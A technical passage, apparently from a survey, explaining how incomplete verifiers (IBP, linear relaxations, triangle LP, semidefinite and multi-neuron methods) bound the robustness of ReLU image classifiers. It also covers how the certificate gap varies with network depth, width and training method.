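The table collects the upper bounds and applies them to four values of c. The certified radius is explained below it.

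| Method | Upper bound on y | c = 1.5 | c = 2.5 | c = 3.5 | c = 4.5 | Certifies every radius below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 4 | no | no | no | yes | c/4 |
| Linear relaxation, slope 0 | 3 | no | no | yes | yes | c/3 |
| Fast-Lin (slope 1/2) | 2.5 | no | no | yes | yes | c/2.5 |
| Linear relaxation, slope 1 | 2 | no | yes | yes | yes | c/2 |
| Triangle LP | 2 | no | yes | yes | yes | c/2 |
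| Exact | 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes | c |

The input is robust in all four cases, so each "no" means the method failed to certify a robust input. At c = 2.5, Fast-Lin's lower bound on the margin is exactly zero, which is not enough to prove robustness. All the incomplete methods succeed at c = 4.5, but none does at c = 1.5, although the true margin there never falls below 0.5.

The radii follow from scaling the box so that each input varies between −r and r. The three hidden units have no added constants, so every interval becomes r times as wide. Multiplying l and u by r leaves the slopes of the upper lines, u/(u − l), unchanged and multiplies the constants in those lines by r. The bounds on y therefore become 4r, 3r, 2.5r, 2r and r. IBP certifies the input when 4r < c, so it certifies every radius below c/4. The exact limit is c, so the radius ratios are 0.25 for IBP, 0.33 for slope 0,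 0.4 for Fast-Lin and 0.5 for slope 1 and the triangle LP. These ratios describe one network built to separate the methods and are not estimates for trained networks, where the constants are not zero and the ratio differs from image to image.

### How early errors make later units unstable

All the hidden units in the example are in the first layer, where cheap bounds on each unit's input are exact. From the second layer on, the bounds l and u are themselves results of an approximation, and every method described here builds its relaxation on them. At z = 0, where the true output is 0, the upper line of an unstable unit has the height

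−lu/(u − l)

This is the line's largest error, and it grows whenever either bound moves further from zero. Loose bounds also make some stable units look unstable, which adds this error to those units.

We can add a fourth unit, h₄ = ReLU(y − 2.5), that takes the example's output y, with the inputs again between −1 and 1. Since y is always between 0 and 1, this unit's input is between −2.5 and −1.5, so the unit is always off. The next table shows the triangle LP's results for h₄ when different methods supply the bounds on the unit's input.

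| Source of the bounds on h₄'s input | Lower and upper bound | Status of h₄ | Triangle LP's upper bound on h₄ |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | −3.5 and 1.5 | unstable | 0.9 |
| Linear relaxation, slope 0 | −3.5 and 0.5 | unstable | 0.375 |
| Linear relaxation, slope 1 for h₃ | upper bound −0.5 | always off | 0 |
| Exact | −2.5 and −1.5 | always off | 0 |

With the IBP bounds, the upper line for h₄ is 0.3(y + 1). The LP's first-layer constraints imply y ≤ 2, so the unit's input is at most −0.5 and its output must be 0. But the line was fixed before the LP ran and the LP can't change it, so it still allows an output of 0.9 at y = 2.

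A linear relaxation with good slopes can therefore beat a triangle LP built on poor intermediate bounds. Xu and colleagues use this in α-CROWN. The bounds on each hidden unit's input also depend on the slopes in earlier layers, so adjusting those slopes to improve the final bound can also tighten the intermediate bounds. The upper bound on h₄'s input is 0.5 − α, where α is the slope for h₃. If the search starts at α = 0, the bound becomes negative once α passes 0.5, and the verifier can then treat h₄ as off without approximating it. An LP solver cannot do the same in one run, because making l and u variables would make the problem nonlinear.

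In Xu and colleagues' comparison, the LP starts out much tighter than linear relaxation with slopes set by a simple rule, but α-CROWN, which optimises the slopes, soon becomes tighter than the LP. Rebuilding the LP with the improved intermediate bounds then gives a slightly tighter result than α-CROWN's. The tightness of an LP certificate therefore depends on how the verifier obtained the intermediate bounds. Xu and colleagues also report that optimising the slopes on a GPU can be ten to a hundred times faster than solving an LP.

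Better intermediate bounds take more computation. CROWN treats each hidden unit as an output and runs the backward substitution for it, starting with the earliest layers. Zhang and colleagues give the total time for m layers of n units as proportional to m²n³. The triangle LP can also bound every hidden unit, and in the example this would show that h₄ is off. But Salman and colleagues note that a practical network may require solving millions of these linear programs.

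A common compromise is CROWN-IBP, which uses interval arithmetic for the hidden units and a single backward pass for the output. Tang shows that IBP, CROWN-IBP and CROWN are one algorithm with different settings for how many layers the verifier unrolls backwards when it bounds each unit. IBP unrolls none, CROWN always unrolls back to the input, and CROWN-IBP does so only at the last layer. If another layer follows h₄ in the four-unit network, CROWN-IBP gives h₄'s input the loose bound in the table's first row. It therefore treats h₄ as unstable, and the final pass allows h₄ an output of 0.9.

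When a verifier wrongly counts a unit as unstable, the next layer's intervals become wider. More of that layer's units then cross zero, and each needs its own relaxation. This is one reason to expect the gap to grow with depth. A larger perturbation radius has a similar effect because it widens the first layer's intervals and makes more units unstable from the start.

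## What the best single-neuron LP leaves unproved

Better slopes and tighter bounds on hidden units can improve a certificate only up to a limit, which Salman and colleagues identified and measured. Their framework covers IBP, Fast-Lin, CROWN, DeepPoly and several other verifiers, all of which replace each unit's activation function separately with a convex region that contains the function's graph. For a ReLU, the smallest such region is the triangle, so none of these verifiers can give a better bound than the triangle LP, provided the LP uses the best available bounds l and u for every hidden unit.

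### One limit for many methods

The LP that meets this condition is called LP-ALL. It goes through the network from the first layer to the last and solves two linear programs for each hidden unit, one for l and one for u. It then solves one more for each rival class. Narrowing a unit's interval gives a smaller triangle inside the old one, which shrinks the feasible set of every later LP, so its bound can't get looser. A method that starts from wider intervals, or keeps only some of each triangle's constraints, therefore can't give a tighter bound than LP-ALL. This includes α-CROWN, which gave tighter bounds than an LP only because that LP used looser bounds on the hidden units.

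Some verifiers solve a dual problem instead. One version might seem able to exceed the limit because it starts from the exact problem, with the ReLU itself in place of the triangle. The verifier stops requiring the network's equations to hold and, for each equation, adds to the margin the amount by which it fails times a multiplier. The real network satisfies every equation, so its added terms are zero, and the minimum of the new problem cannot exceed the true minimum margin. The dual bound is the largest such minimum over all choices of multipliers.

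Without the equations, the units no longer depend on one another. For a unit with input z, the remaining task is to minimise

μz − λ·max(z, 0)  over l ≤ z ≤ u

where μ and λ depend on the prices. This function is straight on either side of zero, so its minimum is at z = l, z = 0 or z = u. The corresponding points on the ReLU's graph are (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), which are the three corners of the triangle. Minimising μz − λy over the whole triangle also leads to a corner. Replacing the ReLU by its triangle therefore changes nothing, whatever the prices, and the dual of the exact problem has the same value as the dual of the LP. Since a linear program and its dual have the same optimum, both equal the LP's own bound.

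Salman and colleagues prove this for other activation functions too, including the sigmoid and max pooling over disjoint windows. The relaxed problem is then no longer an LP, and the textbook condition for it to match its dual can fail. They prove the match instead by showing that small violations of the constraints change the optimum by at most a proportional amount.

### How much an optimal LP recovers

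The theorem doesn't establish how far the limit is from the exact answer. To measure that gap, Salman and colleagues compared LP-ALL with LP-GREEDY, a bound that is quick to compute, and with the MILP verifier of Tjeng and colleagues, which had 3,600 seconds per image. LP-GREEDY comes from Wong and Kolter's *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (2018). It sets the LP's dual variables by a fixed rule in one backward pass and gives the same bounds as Fast-Lin, so it is a linear relaxation with parallel lines. The study took 22 CPU-years because it required about 100 million solver jobs.

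The table gives errors on the MNIST test set. MLP-A has one hidden layer of 500 units, and MLP-B has two of 100 units each. NOR stands for normal training, ADV for training on PGD examples, and LPD for training against Wong and Kolter's bound. The NOR rows describe one network at two radii, while each ADV or LPD row describes a separate network trained for the radius shown. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

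| Network and radius | Exact error (MILP) | LP-ALL error | LP-GREEDY error | Recovered by solving the LP | Left by the relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOR-MLP-B, ε = 0.02 | 10.16–13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% | 8.70 points | 12.93–16.25 points |
| NOR-MLP-B, ε = 0.03 | 20.43–48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% | 10.15 points | 17.03–45.27 points |
| ADV-MLP-B, ε = 0.03 | 4.18–5.78% | 10.04% | 13.40% | 3.36 points | 4.26–5.86 points |
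| ADV-MLP-B, ε = 0.1 | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% | 9.75 points | 27.22–45.34 points |
| ADV-MLP-A, ε = 0.1 | 14.36–30.81% | 60.14% | 67.50% | 7.36 points | 29.33–45.78 points |
| LPD-MLP-B, ε = 0.1 | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% | 1.08 points | 2.79 points |
| LPD-MLP-B, ε = 0.2 | 36.33% | 37.50% | 41.67% | 4.17 points | 1.17 points |
| LPD-MLP-B, ε = 0.3 | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% | 6.68 points | 0.32 points |

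These columns split LP-GREEDY's certificate gap into two parts. Greedy solving causes the first through poor slopes and poor bounds on the hidden units, and LP-ALL removes it. The triangles themselves cause the rest, which no verifier in the framework can remove.

On ADV-MLP-B at ε = 0.1, LP-GREEDY's gap is between 36.97 and 55.09 points. Solving the LP optimally recovers 9.75 of them but still fails to verify between 41% and 54% of the robust images. On LPD-MLP-B at ε = 0.3, the LP recovers 6.68 of the 7.00 points, so almost all of the gap came from greedy solving. On the LPD network for ε = 0.1, the LP recovers only 1.08 of the 3.87 points, but the remaining 2.79 points are just 3.3% of the robust images.

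How much the limit matters therefore depends on how the network was trained. Salman and colleagues stress the failures and conclude that the optimal LP does not significantly close the gap. This conclusion is fair for the NOR and ADV networks. For the LPD networks at large radii, they accept that the relative improvement is large but consider it less useful because these networks make so many errors. The one for ε = 0.3 misclassifies 39.22% of the unaltered images.

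The MLP-A row shows most directly how much the triangle relaxation loses. The network has only one hidden layer, so even simple bounds on its hidden units are exact, and errors can't build up from layer to layer. The relaxation still leaves at least 29 percentage points unproved. The row's label is misleading, however, because Salman and colleagues list the network as PGD-trained, but its PGD and MILP errors are exactly those that Tjeng and colleagues published for SDP_d-MLP_A, which was trained with a semidefinite relaxation.

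### The same limit measured in radii

In a second experiment, Salman and colleagues measured the largest radius each method could certify, using ten test images per dataset and larger networks. They had no exact distortions for these networks, so they compared the certified radii with the smallest radius at which PGD found an adversarial example. On MNIST, the PGD radius was 1.5 to 5 times the certified radius for the NOR and ADV networks, and less than 1.5 times for the LPD networks. On CIFAR-10, it was about 1.5 to 2 times the certified radius for every kind of training.

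These factors overstate the looseness by an unknown amount because the comparison is with PGD. The search for the LP radii was also coarse, stopping at a precision of 5% of the LP-GREEDY radius, so the true LP radii could be slightly larger. Several of the reported LP averages are exactly 1.05 times the greedy average, which is a single step.

This experiment also tested an intermediate method, LP-LAST, which solves only the final LP and takes greedy bounds for the hidden units. On a normally trained MNIST network with two convolutional layers, the average certified radius was 0.0150 for LP-GREEDY, 0.0163 for LP-LAST and 0.0189 for LP-ALL. About two thirds of LP-ALL's gain over LP-GREEDY came from better bounds on the hidden units. PGD's average was far higher, at 0.0527.

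### What separate triangles leave out

The three-unit example used above to compare the bounds also shows what is missing from the LP. Its first two units receive z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂. Since ReLU(z) = (z + |z|)/2, their outputs add up to

h₁ + h₂ = x₁ + (|z₁| + |z₂|)/2

The network then subtracts h₃, which is at least x₁, so its output y is at most (|z₁| + |z₂|)/2. The tightest bound the verifier can prove on y depends on which pairs (z₁, z₂) it allows.

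| Relaxation | Pairs allowed | Largest value of \|z₁\| + \|z₂\| | Upper bound on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate triangles | square: each between −2 and 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Semidefinite | disc: z₁² + z₂² ≤ 4 | 2√2 | 1.41 |
| Joint constraint on both units | diamond: \|z₁\| + \|z₂\| ≤ 2 | 2 | 1 |

The diamond is the exact set, and the exact maximum of y is 1. With a margin of 1.5 − y, both tighter relaxations prove robustness, but the triangle LP does not.

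Multi-neuron relaxations address the last row. *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification* (Singh, Ganvir and colleagues, 2019) introduced k-ReLU, which encloses the joint inputs of k units in a layer in a shape with more sides than a box, then computes a convex region for all k inputs and outputs at once. In the example, k = 2 gives h₁ + h₂ ≤ x₁ + 1, whereas the separate triangles give only h₁ + h₂ ≤ x₁ + 2. Adding just the tighter constraint makes the LP exact.

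The gain from grouping units comes from relations between their inputs. If the pair (z₁, z₂) could reach every point of the square, grouping would gain nothing, because the individual triangles would already give the smallest convex region for the whole layer, as Salman and colleagues prove. A verifier for a real network also needs a way to choose which units to group, since a layer of 100 units contains 161,700 groups of three. *PRIMA* (Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues, 2022) uses many small overlapping groups and approximates their joint regions, so it can still lose relations outside the chosen groups.

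Splitting restores such relations without adding joint constraints. In each subproblem, a split unit is exactly linear, so the LP keeps its dependence on the inputs and, through them, on the other units. One split may not be enough. If the verifier splits only h₁ in the example, the LP's bound on the half where h₁ is on remains 2. If it also splits h₂, the bound is at most 1 in all four cases, even if h₃ keeps its triangle. The MILP results above also rely on branch and bound. On ADV-MLP-B at ε = 0.1, MILP proved 65.63% of the test images robust, compared with 38.41% for LP-ALL. The LP's gap is therefore at least 27 percentage points, and it may be larger because MILP timed out on some images.

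### Semidefinite relaxations

A semidefinite relaxation replaces the triangle with quadratic conditions. A ReLU's input z and output y satisfy y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y(y − z) = 0, and these conditions hold exactly when y = max(0, z). The verifier introduces a separate variable for each product of two values in the network and arranges these variables in a matrix. For values the network actually computes, this matrix has rank 1 and is positive semidefinite (it has no negative eigenvalues). Dropping the rank condition makes the problem convex. The remaining constraints still link pairs of units, which shrinks the example's square to a disc.

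The method is computationally demanding because its matrix is large. For an MNIST classifier with a single layer of 200 ReLUs, the matrix has 986 rows and columns, or about a million entries. Chiu and Zhang (2023), in *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations*, limit its rank to 10 so that they only need to store a thin factor of it. This makes the problem nonconvex, so an ordinary solver might stop at a point that isn't the minimum. Even then, the Lagrange multipliers it returns give a valid lower bound on the margin after a correction. If that bound is below the minimum the solver found, the verifier raises the rank and continues.

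Chiu and Zhang tested this method on the MLP-B networks from the LP study. Their strongest version also includes LP-ALL's bounds on the hidden units. The table shows how many of the first 1,000 correctly classified images each method certified. The shares in the last column are minimums because they use the number of images that survived PGD in place of exact answers, which were not available.

| Network and radius | Survive PGD | LP-ALL | Semidefinite | α,β-CROWN | Minimum share of the LP's gap closed by the semidefinite method |
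|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOR-MLP-B, ε = 0.03 | 775 | 278 | 729 | 713 | 90.7% |
| ADV-MLP-B, ε = 0.1 | 831 | 314 | 791 | 791 | 92.3% |
| LPD-MLP-B, ε = 0.1 | 868 | 829 | 855 | 818 | 66.7% |

On ADV-MLP-B, the LP missed between 477 and 517 of these images, or 60% to 62% of the robust ones. This range is much narrower than the one the MILP timeouts left, though these 1,000 images seem to be harder than average, since the LP certified 31% of them, compared with about 40% of all correctly classified test images in the earlier study. The semidefinite method took 87 seconds per image, the LP took 16 and α,β-CROWN took 2.

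The table's α,β-CROWN count on LPD-MLP-B looks wrong, because a complete verifier should certify at least as many images as the LP, and it certified fewer. Timeouts can't explain this. The limit was 300 seconds, so a single timeout among 1,000 images would have raised the average time to at least 0.3 seconds, and the reported average is 0.2. A likely explanation is that the methods searched different sets of perturbed images. Chiu and Zhang restrict pixels to values between 0 and 1 in their own method. If α,β-CROWN ran without that restriction, it had to rule out more perturbations, and its other counts may be too low as well.

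For the MLP-A network, Tjeng and colleagues list a semidefinite certificate with an error of 34.77%, which is 25.37 points below LP-ALL's. The true error lies between 14.36% and 27.09%, so the semidefinite method closes between 55% and 77% of the LP's gap. This case favours the semidefinite method because the network's training used that kind of bound.

Semidefinite relaxations are not always tighter than the LP. Salman and colleagues point out that the LP can be tighter when a layer has only one unit, because the layer has no pairs of units to link. Chiu and Zhang found that, on a network with nine hidden layers, their method became looser than LP-ALL without bounds on the hidden units but stayed tighter with them.

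A tighter relaxation also helps only if the solver finishes. Maleki, Sidibomma and colleagues (2026) describe an MNIST test in *Cascading Robustness Verification* in which an LP method certified 14% of the images and a semidefinite method certified 22%. Running the LP first and the semidefinite method on the remainder certified 36%, so no image was certified by both methods on their own. They explain that the semidefinite solver often failed to converge. The combination cut the running time from 156 to 72 minutes. PGD-style attacks capped robust accuracy at 48%, so up to 12% of the images were robust but uncertified.

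### Balls instead of boxes

So far, every pixel could change by up to ε independently of the others. Under an l2 limit, the sum of the squared changes cannot exceed ρ², so a large change to one pixel leaves less room for the rest. Bounds that treat each value separately ignore this trade-off. Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *SDP-CROWN* that linear relaxation builds its lines for the smallest box containing the l2 ball. With n values, the corners of that box are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface.

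SDP-CROWN keeps the slopes of the usual lines but computes a better constant term. When the ball is centred at zero, the usual constant is the sum of one error term per unit, while SDP-CROWN uses the square root of the sum of their squares. For example, if 100 values lie in such a ball of radius 1, the sum of their ReLUs is at most 10, reached when every value is 0.1. In the enclosing box, each value x lies between −1 and 1, so its ReLU is at most (x + 1)/2. The 100 error terms of 1/2 add up to 50, and the sum of the x/2 terms is at most 5 on the ball, so the usual bound is 55. SDP-CROWN's constant is √(100 × 1/4) = 5, so its bound is 5 + 5 = 10, which is exact.

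This improvement needs only one extra parameter per layer, so the method can run on networks far too large for a full semidefinite relaxation. On a CIFAR-10 network with about 65,000 units, it certified 63.5% of the images under an l2 limit, while α-CROWN certified 2.5%. Branch and bound helped little, with β-CROWN and BICCOS certifying 5.0% and 6.0%. Even multiplying together simple limits on how much each layer can stretch a perturbation certified 47.5%. There is no exact answer for this network, but because the certificates are sound, at least 63.5% of the images are robust, and α-CROWN missed at least 96% of the robust ones. This result doesn't carry over to l-infinity perturbations, where the allowed set is already a box.

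### Networks with exact relaxed bounds

Many different networks compute the same function, so one could look for a network on which the existing relaxation is already exact instead of tightening the relaxation. For example, when the absolute value is written as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), the triangle LP gives its true maximum on the interval from −1 to 1, because the two upper lines add up to 1.

The larger of two inputs, which can be written as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), is harder to bound. If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the true maximum is 1, but the triangle's upper line gives (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2, which reaches 1.5. The triangle uses only the difference x₁ − x₂, and considering x₁ and x₂ individually adds the valid constraint ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 1 − x₂, which lowers the bound to 1. Salman and colleagues mention relaxations of this kind, which treat a ReLU together with the weighted sum that feeds it, as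 another way past the limit they identified.

A different network for the same function might avoid the problem without any new constraint. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2024) studies this possibility, calling a network precisely analysable if its relaxed bounds are exact on every input box. Tighter relaxations allow such networks to express more functions of one variable. But even with the triangle relaxation, no ReLU network can give exact bounds for some functions of several variables that, like the maximum, are convex, monotone and piecewise linear.

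In *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2020) had already proved that for any continuous function, some ReLU network approximates it as closely as desired and has nearly exact interval bounds. Their theorem is compatible with the result above because it concerns approximation rather than exact representation. It also shows only that such a network exists, not that training will find one or that the network will be of a practical size.

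Multi-neuron relaxations can express more than single-neuron ones, but *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) shows that joint constraints over any fixed number of units and layers are still inexact for some networks. They can become exact if one adds suitable units to the network or divides the input region into convex parts and bounds each part separately.

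## How depth and width change the gap

Errors in one layer's bounds carry over into the next, so an incomplete verifier should miss more of the robust inputs on deeper networks. This is hard to test directly, because a deeper network also learns a different function with a different exact robust accuracy. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem for interval arithmetic by starting with deep linear networks, which have several layers of weights but no ReLUs. Such a network computes a single linear function however many layers it has, so its exact output range is easy to find. Any looseness in the interval bounds comes from computing them one layer at a time.

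### Absolute values before or after multiplying

Let the weight matrices be W₁, …, W_L, with W₁ applied first, and let every input vary by up to ε. The exact box (the smallest one that contains all outputs) and the IBP box have the same centre, the output for the unaltered input. Their radii are

exact radius = |W_L ⋯ W₂W₁| ε

IBP radius = |W_L| ⋯ |W₂| |W₁| ε

where ε stands for a vector with that value in every entry. The exact formula multiplies the matrices first, so positive and negative contributions can cancel before it takes absolute values. IBP takes absolute values in every layer, which removes the signs. Propagation tightness, written τ, is the exact radius divided by the IBP radius. It lies between 0 and 1, and it is 1 when IBP loses nothing.

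For example, take the matrix H with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), which turns x₁ and x₂ into x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. Applying H twice gives 2x₁ and 2x₂, so an even number L of such layers multiplies each input by 2^(L/2), and the exact radius is 2^(L/2)·ε. IBP multiplies the radii by |H|, whose entries are all 1, so each layer adds the two equal incoming radii. This doubles the radius at every layer, and the IBP radius is 2^L·ε.

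| Layers | Exact radius | IBP radius | Tightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2ε | 4ε | 1/2 |
| 4 | 4ε | 16ε | 1/4 |
| 8 | 16ε | 256ε | 1/16 |

In a linear network, the tightness τ is also the ratio of the radius IBP certifies to the true radius. Suppose the output is the margin over one rival class and equals m for the unaltered input. At radius ε, the exact minimum margin is m − rε for some number r, and IBP's lower bound is m − (r/τ)ε. The exact minimum reaches zero at ε = m/r, and IBP's bound reaches zero at ε = τm/r. With eight layers of H, IBP certifies one sixteenth of the true radius. Linear relaxation would be exact on all these networks, because affine layers add no error to its backward pass.

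### When IBP loses nothing

If all weights are non-negative, taking absolute values changes nothing and the two formulas agree. Some networks with negative weights also have a tightness of 1. In a two-layer linear network, each input reaches each output along one path per hidden unit, and each path contributes the product of its two weights. Mao and colleagues prove that IBP is exact if and only if, for every input and output, no two paths between them have opposite signs. Two layers of H fail this condition because x₂ contributes to the first output with weight 1 through one hidden unit and −1 through the other.

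The condition is strict. Once the layers are multiplied, four overall weights connect any two inputs to any two outputs. If IBP is exact and none of the individual weights is zero, an even number of these four must be negative. Four paths through any one hidden unit connect the same inputs and outputs, and the product of their path weights is positive because each of the unit's two incoming and two outgoing weights appears in it twice. When IBP is exact, all paths between the same input and output have the same sign, so each path weight has the same sign as its overall weight. The product of the four overall weights is therefore positive too.

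For a function with d inputs and d outputs, choosing the signs of one row and one column of overall weights therefore fixes all the others. With d = 10, 19 of the 100 signs are free. Mao and colleagues conclude that tight IBP bounds severely restrict a network, which fits the low accuracy of networks trained with IBP. The sign restriction depends on the assumption about zeros, however. H has one negative entry out of four, yet IBP is exact on a network that copies its inputs and then applies H, because each input has only one path to each output.

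### Random weights at the start of training

Before training, the weights are random numbers with mean zero, so the paths between an input and an output have random signs. The sum of n such path products typically grows like √n, while the sum of their absolute values grows like n. For a two-layer linear network with n hidden units and normally distributed weights, Mao and colleagues derive the exact ratio of the average radii:

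τ(n) = √π · Γ((n + 1)/2) / (n · Γ(n/2)) ≈ √(π/(2n))

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The formula gives 0.125 for 100 hidden units and 0.056 for 500.

Grouping the matrices into pairs extends the two-layer bound to deeper networks. Each pair reduces the ratio by at least the two-layer factor, so a network with L layers and at least n units in every hidden layer has a tightness of at most τ(n)^⌊L/2⌋. For seven layers with 500 units each, tightness is at most 0.056³, or about 0.0002. Tightness at initialisation therefore falls polynomially with width but exponentially with depth.

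Making the random weights smaller doesn't help, because both radii shrink by the same factor. Shi and colleagues designed an initialisation for IBP training that keeps the boxes about the same size from layer to layer. When Mao and colleagues used it, tightness still fell exponentially with depth. So the size of an IBP box isn't enough to tell how loose it is.

### A local version for ReLU networks

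The tightness of a ReLU network depends on the image, because different images turn on different units. But if no unit's input is exactly zero at a given image, the same units stay on throughout a small enough ball around it. Within that ball the network is linear, and the two formulas apply once the rows of weights feeding the off units are set to zero. Mao and colleagues call the result local tightness.

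In a randomly initialised two-layer network, about half the units are off for any given image. Only about n/2 paths remain, so tightness should be about √2, or 1.414, times that of the linear network. In simulations on MNIST, the ratio was 1.417 for a fully connected network and 1.423 for a convolutional one. In randomly initialised convolutional networks for CIFAR-10, tightness also fell with width and depth, as predicted.

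At the radii used in robustness tests, some units switch on or off inside the ball, so local tightness only approximates the true tightness. To test the approximation, Mao and colleagues calculated the true tightness with MILP for a small three-layer convolutional network trained on MNIST with either PGD or IBP at ε = 0.05. The mean relative error was at most 0.5% for radii up to 0.05 and reached 2.2% at 0.1. On CIFAR-10, the error stayed below 0.3% for the PGD-trained network, while local tightness was about 1.2% too high for the IBP-trained one.

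These errors are small enough for comparing architectures, at least on networks like these. Mao and colleagues attribute the good agreement to the low share of unstable units, which they put at about 1% for the networks and radii usual in this research. But 11% of units were unstable in the PGD-trained convolutional network that Tjeng and colleagues verified at ε = 0.1, so local tightness may be less accurate there.

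### Depth and width after IBP training

IBP training penalises loose boxes, so it raises tightness, which starts very low. Mao and colleagues trained convolutional networks with 3 to 13 layers on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255. A deeper network should fit its training data better, so they recorded the share of training images that IBP certified. This share peaked at seven layers and then fell, while tightness dropped quickly up to seven layers and then rose. They interpret the rise as a sign that training restricted the deeper networks' weights more heavily, which reduced their accuracy.

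They then varied the width of CNN7, a seven-layer convolutional network common in research on certified training, from half to 16 times the standard size. Each increase in width raised the share of training images that were certified, but by less each time, while tightness gradually fell.

The first experiment varies depth and the second varies width, but neither measures a certificate gap, because neither includes exact robust accuracy. IBP may certify more images on a wider network because the network is more robust. The results suggest this, since IBP certified more images even though its bounds became looser.

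The effect of width on test images is consistent with this. Mao and colleagues certified these networks with MN-BAB, a complete branch-and-bound verifier, using a limit of 1,000 seconds. The table gives their results for IBP training. TinyImageNet is a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes.

| Dataset and radius | Increase in width | Accuracy without perturbation | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
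| MNIST, 0.1 | 4 times | 98.83% → 98.86% | 98.10% → 98.23% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 4 times | 97.44% → 97.66% | 93.26% → 93.35% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 2 times | 67.93% → 68.06% | 55.85% → 56.18% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 2 times | 47.35% → 47.83% | 34.17% → 33.98% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 2 times | 25.33% → 25.40% | 19.46% → 19.92% |

Mao and colleagues write that extra width improves certified accuracy in all settings, but it falls slightly in the fourth row. The gains are also small, at 9 and 13 images out of 10,000 on MNIST. With SABR, a related method that trains on smaller boxes, certified accuracy rose in all five settings, by 0.12 to 0.83 points. MN-BAB is complete apart from its time limit, so these gains probably come more from the networks being more robust than from tighter certificates.

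Width makes a much bigger difference in a fully connected MNIST network with six hidden layers, trained with IBP at ε = 0.1. The second column of the next table shows the values from the formula for random weights, for a linear network of the same depth and width.

| Units per hidden layer | Upper limit on tightness with random weights | Tightness after training | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
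| 100 | 0.0020 | 0.871 | 67.71% |
| 200 | 0.0007 | 0.857 | 73.77% |
| 400 | 0.0002 | 0.803 | 79.89% |

With random weights, quadrupling the network's width lowers the limit by a factor of about eight. After training, the same change lowers tightness by only 8%, and certified accuracy rises by 12 points.

### Why extra width helps after training

Width loosens the bounds at initialisation because it adds paths with random signs. Training can adjust the signs, and a wider layer makes it easier to avoid conflicts between paths. A simple example is a linear network that subtracts the mean of three inputs from each of them. Its first output is (2x₁ − x₂ − x₃)/3, so the exact radius is 4ε/3, as it is for the other two outputs.

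The three outputs always add up to zero, so two hidden units are enough to compute them, for example x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₃. Each hidden unit has a radius of 2ε. The first output is two thirds of the first hidden unit plus a third of the second, so IBP gives it a radius of 2ε, and its tightness is 2/3. The bound is loose because x₂ reaches this output with weight −2/3 along one path and 1/3 along the other. With any other choice of two hidden units, some input still reaches at least one output along paths with opposite signs. With three hidden units, the first layer can copy the inputs, and IBP is exact.

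Mao and colleagues prove a similar result for data with d values per example that vary in only k directions, chosen at random. A linear layer with k units can store every example without loss, and a second layer can reconstruct it. But passing a box through these two layers widens it. The IBP radius grows in proportion to k, and even the radius of the exact box grows like √k. If k = 100 and d is very large, the IBP box is about 64 times as wide as the input box, and the exact box is about 8 times as wide. A layer with d units can instead copy every value, which leaves the box unchanged.

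Images have many pixels but seem to vary in far fewer directions, so a layer wide enough to represent the images may still be too narrow for their boxes. This explains why a certifiable network might need more width than an ordinary one, but the theorem is about linear reconstruction, so it can't be used to predict how wide a classifier should be. Mao and colleagues also suggest that a wide network needs less correction during training than a deep one, because width lowers the initial tightness only polynomially.

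### Linear bounds compared with exact distortions

The argument about cancelling paths doesn't apply to linear relaxation or the triangle LP, which lose precision only at unstable ReLUs. Tjeng and colleagues provide some evidence on how depth affects these methods. They used two MNIST classifiers from Weng and colleagues, which they describe as having two and three hidden layers of 20 units each, and found that the best l-infinity certificate was less than half the exact minimal distortion.

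The gap between the exact distortion and the best certified bound was larger on the deeper network. The bounds came from four incomplete methods: two that used linear programs (LPs), Fast-Lin, and Fast-Lip, which computes an upper bound on how quickly the margin can change near the image. Solving linear programs would not have removed the gap. Weng and colleagues found that their own bounds were usually within about 10% of LP-based ones, and always within 35%.

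Of the comparisons with exact answers described so far, only this one changes depth while keeping the width, dataset and type of training the same. The evidence is limited because there is one small network at each depth, and the deeper one also has 20 more ReLUs. Testing a deeper network with the same total number of ReLUs as the shallower one would show whether the extra layer itself makes a difference.

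Larger networks show a similar pattern, but they differ from smaller ones in more than depth. Tjeng and colleagues verified LP_d-CNN_A and LP_d-CNN_B, two convolutional MNIST networks trained using a relaxation's bound. LP_d-CNN_B has four convolutional layers instead of two, one more fully connected layer and more filters. The gaps below are calculated from the published error rates.

| Radius | Gap on the smaller network | Gap on the larger network | Missed shares |
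|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.44 points | 1.71–1.72 points | 1.5% and 1.8% |
| 0.3 | 9.24 points | 17.79–17.86 points | 12.5% and 23.5% |

The larger network has the larger gap at both radii, but its extra depth, its extra width and differences between the training runs could all contribute. The LP also had a large gap on MLP-A, which has only one hidden layer, so depth is not necessary for a large gap.

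### How relaxation errors pass through the layers

Tang bounds the error of linear relaxation with parallel lines, as in Fast-Lin. Each unstable ReLU adds an error of at most the vertical distance between its two lines. The later layers multiply this error by the absolute value of the overall weight connecting the unit to the output in the relaxed network. The total error is at most the sum of these products over all hidden layers. Adding layers adds terms to the sum but also changes the weights on the earlier terms, so the sum can grow or shrink.

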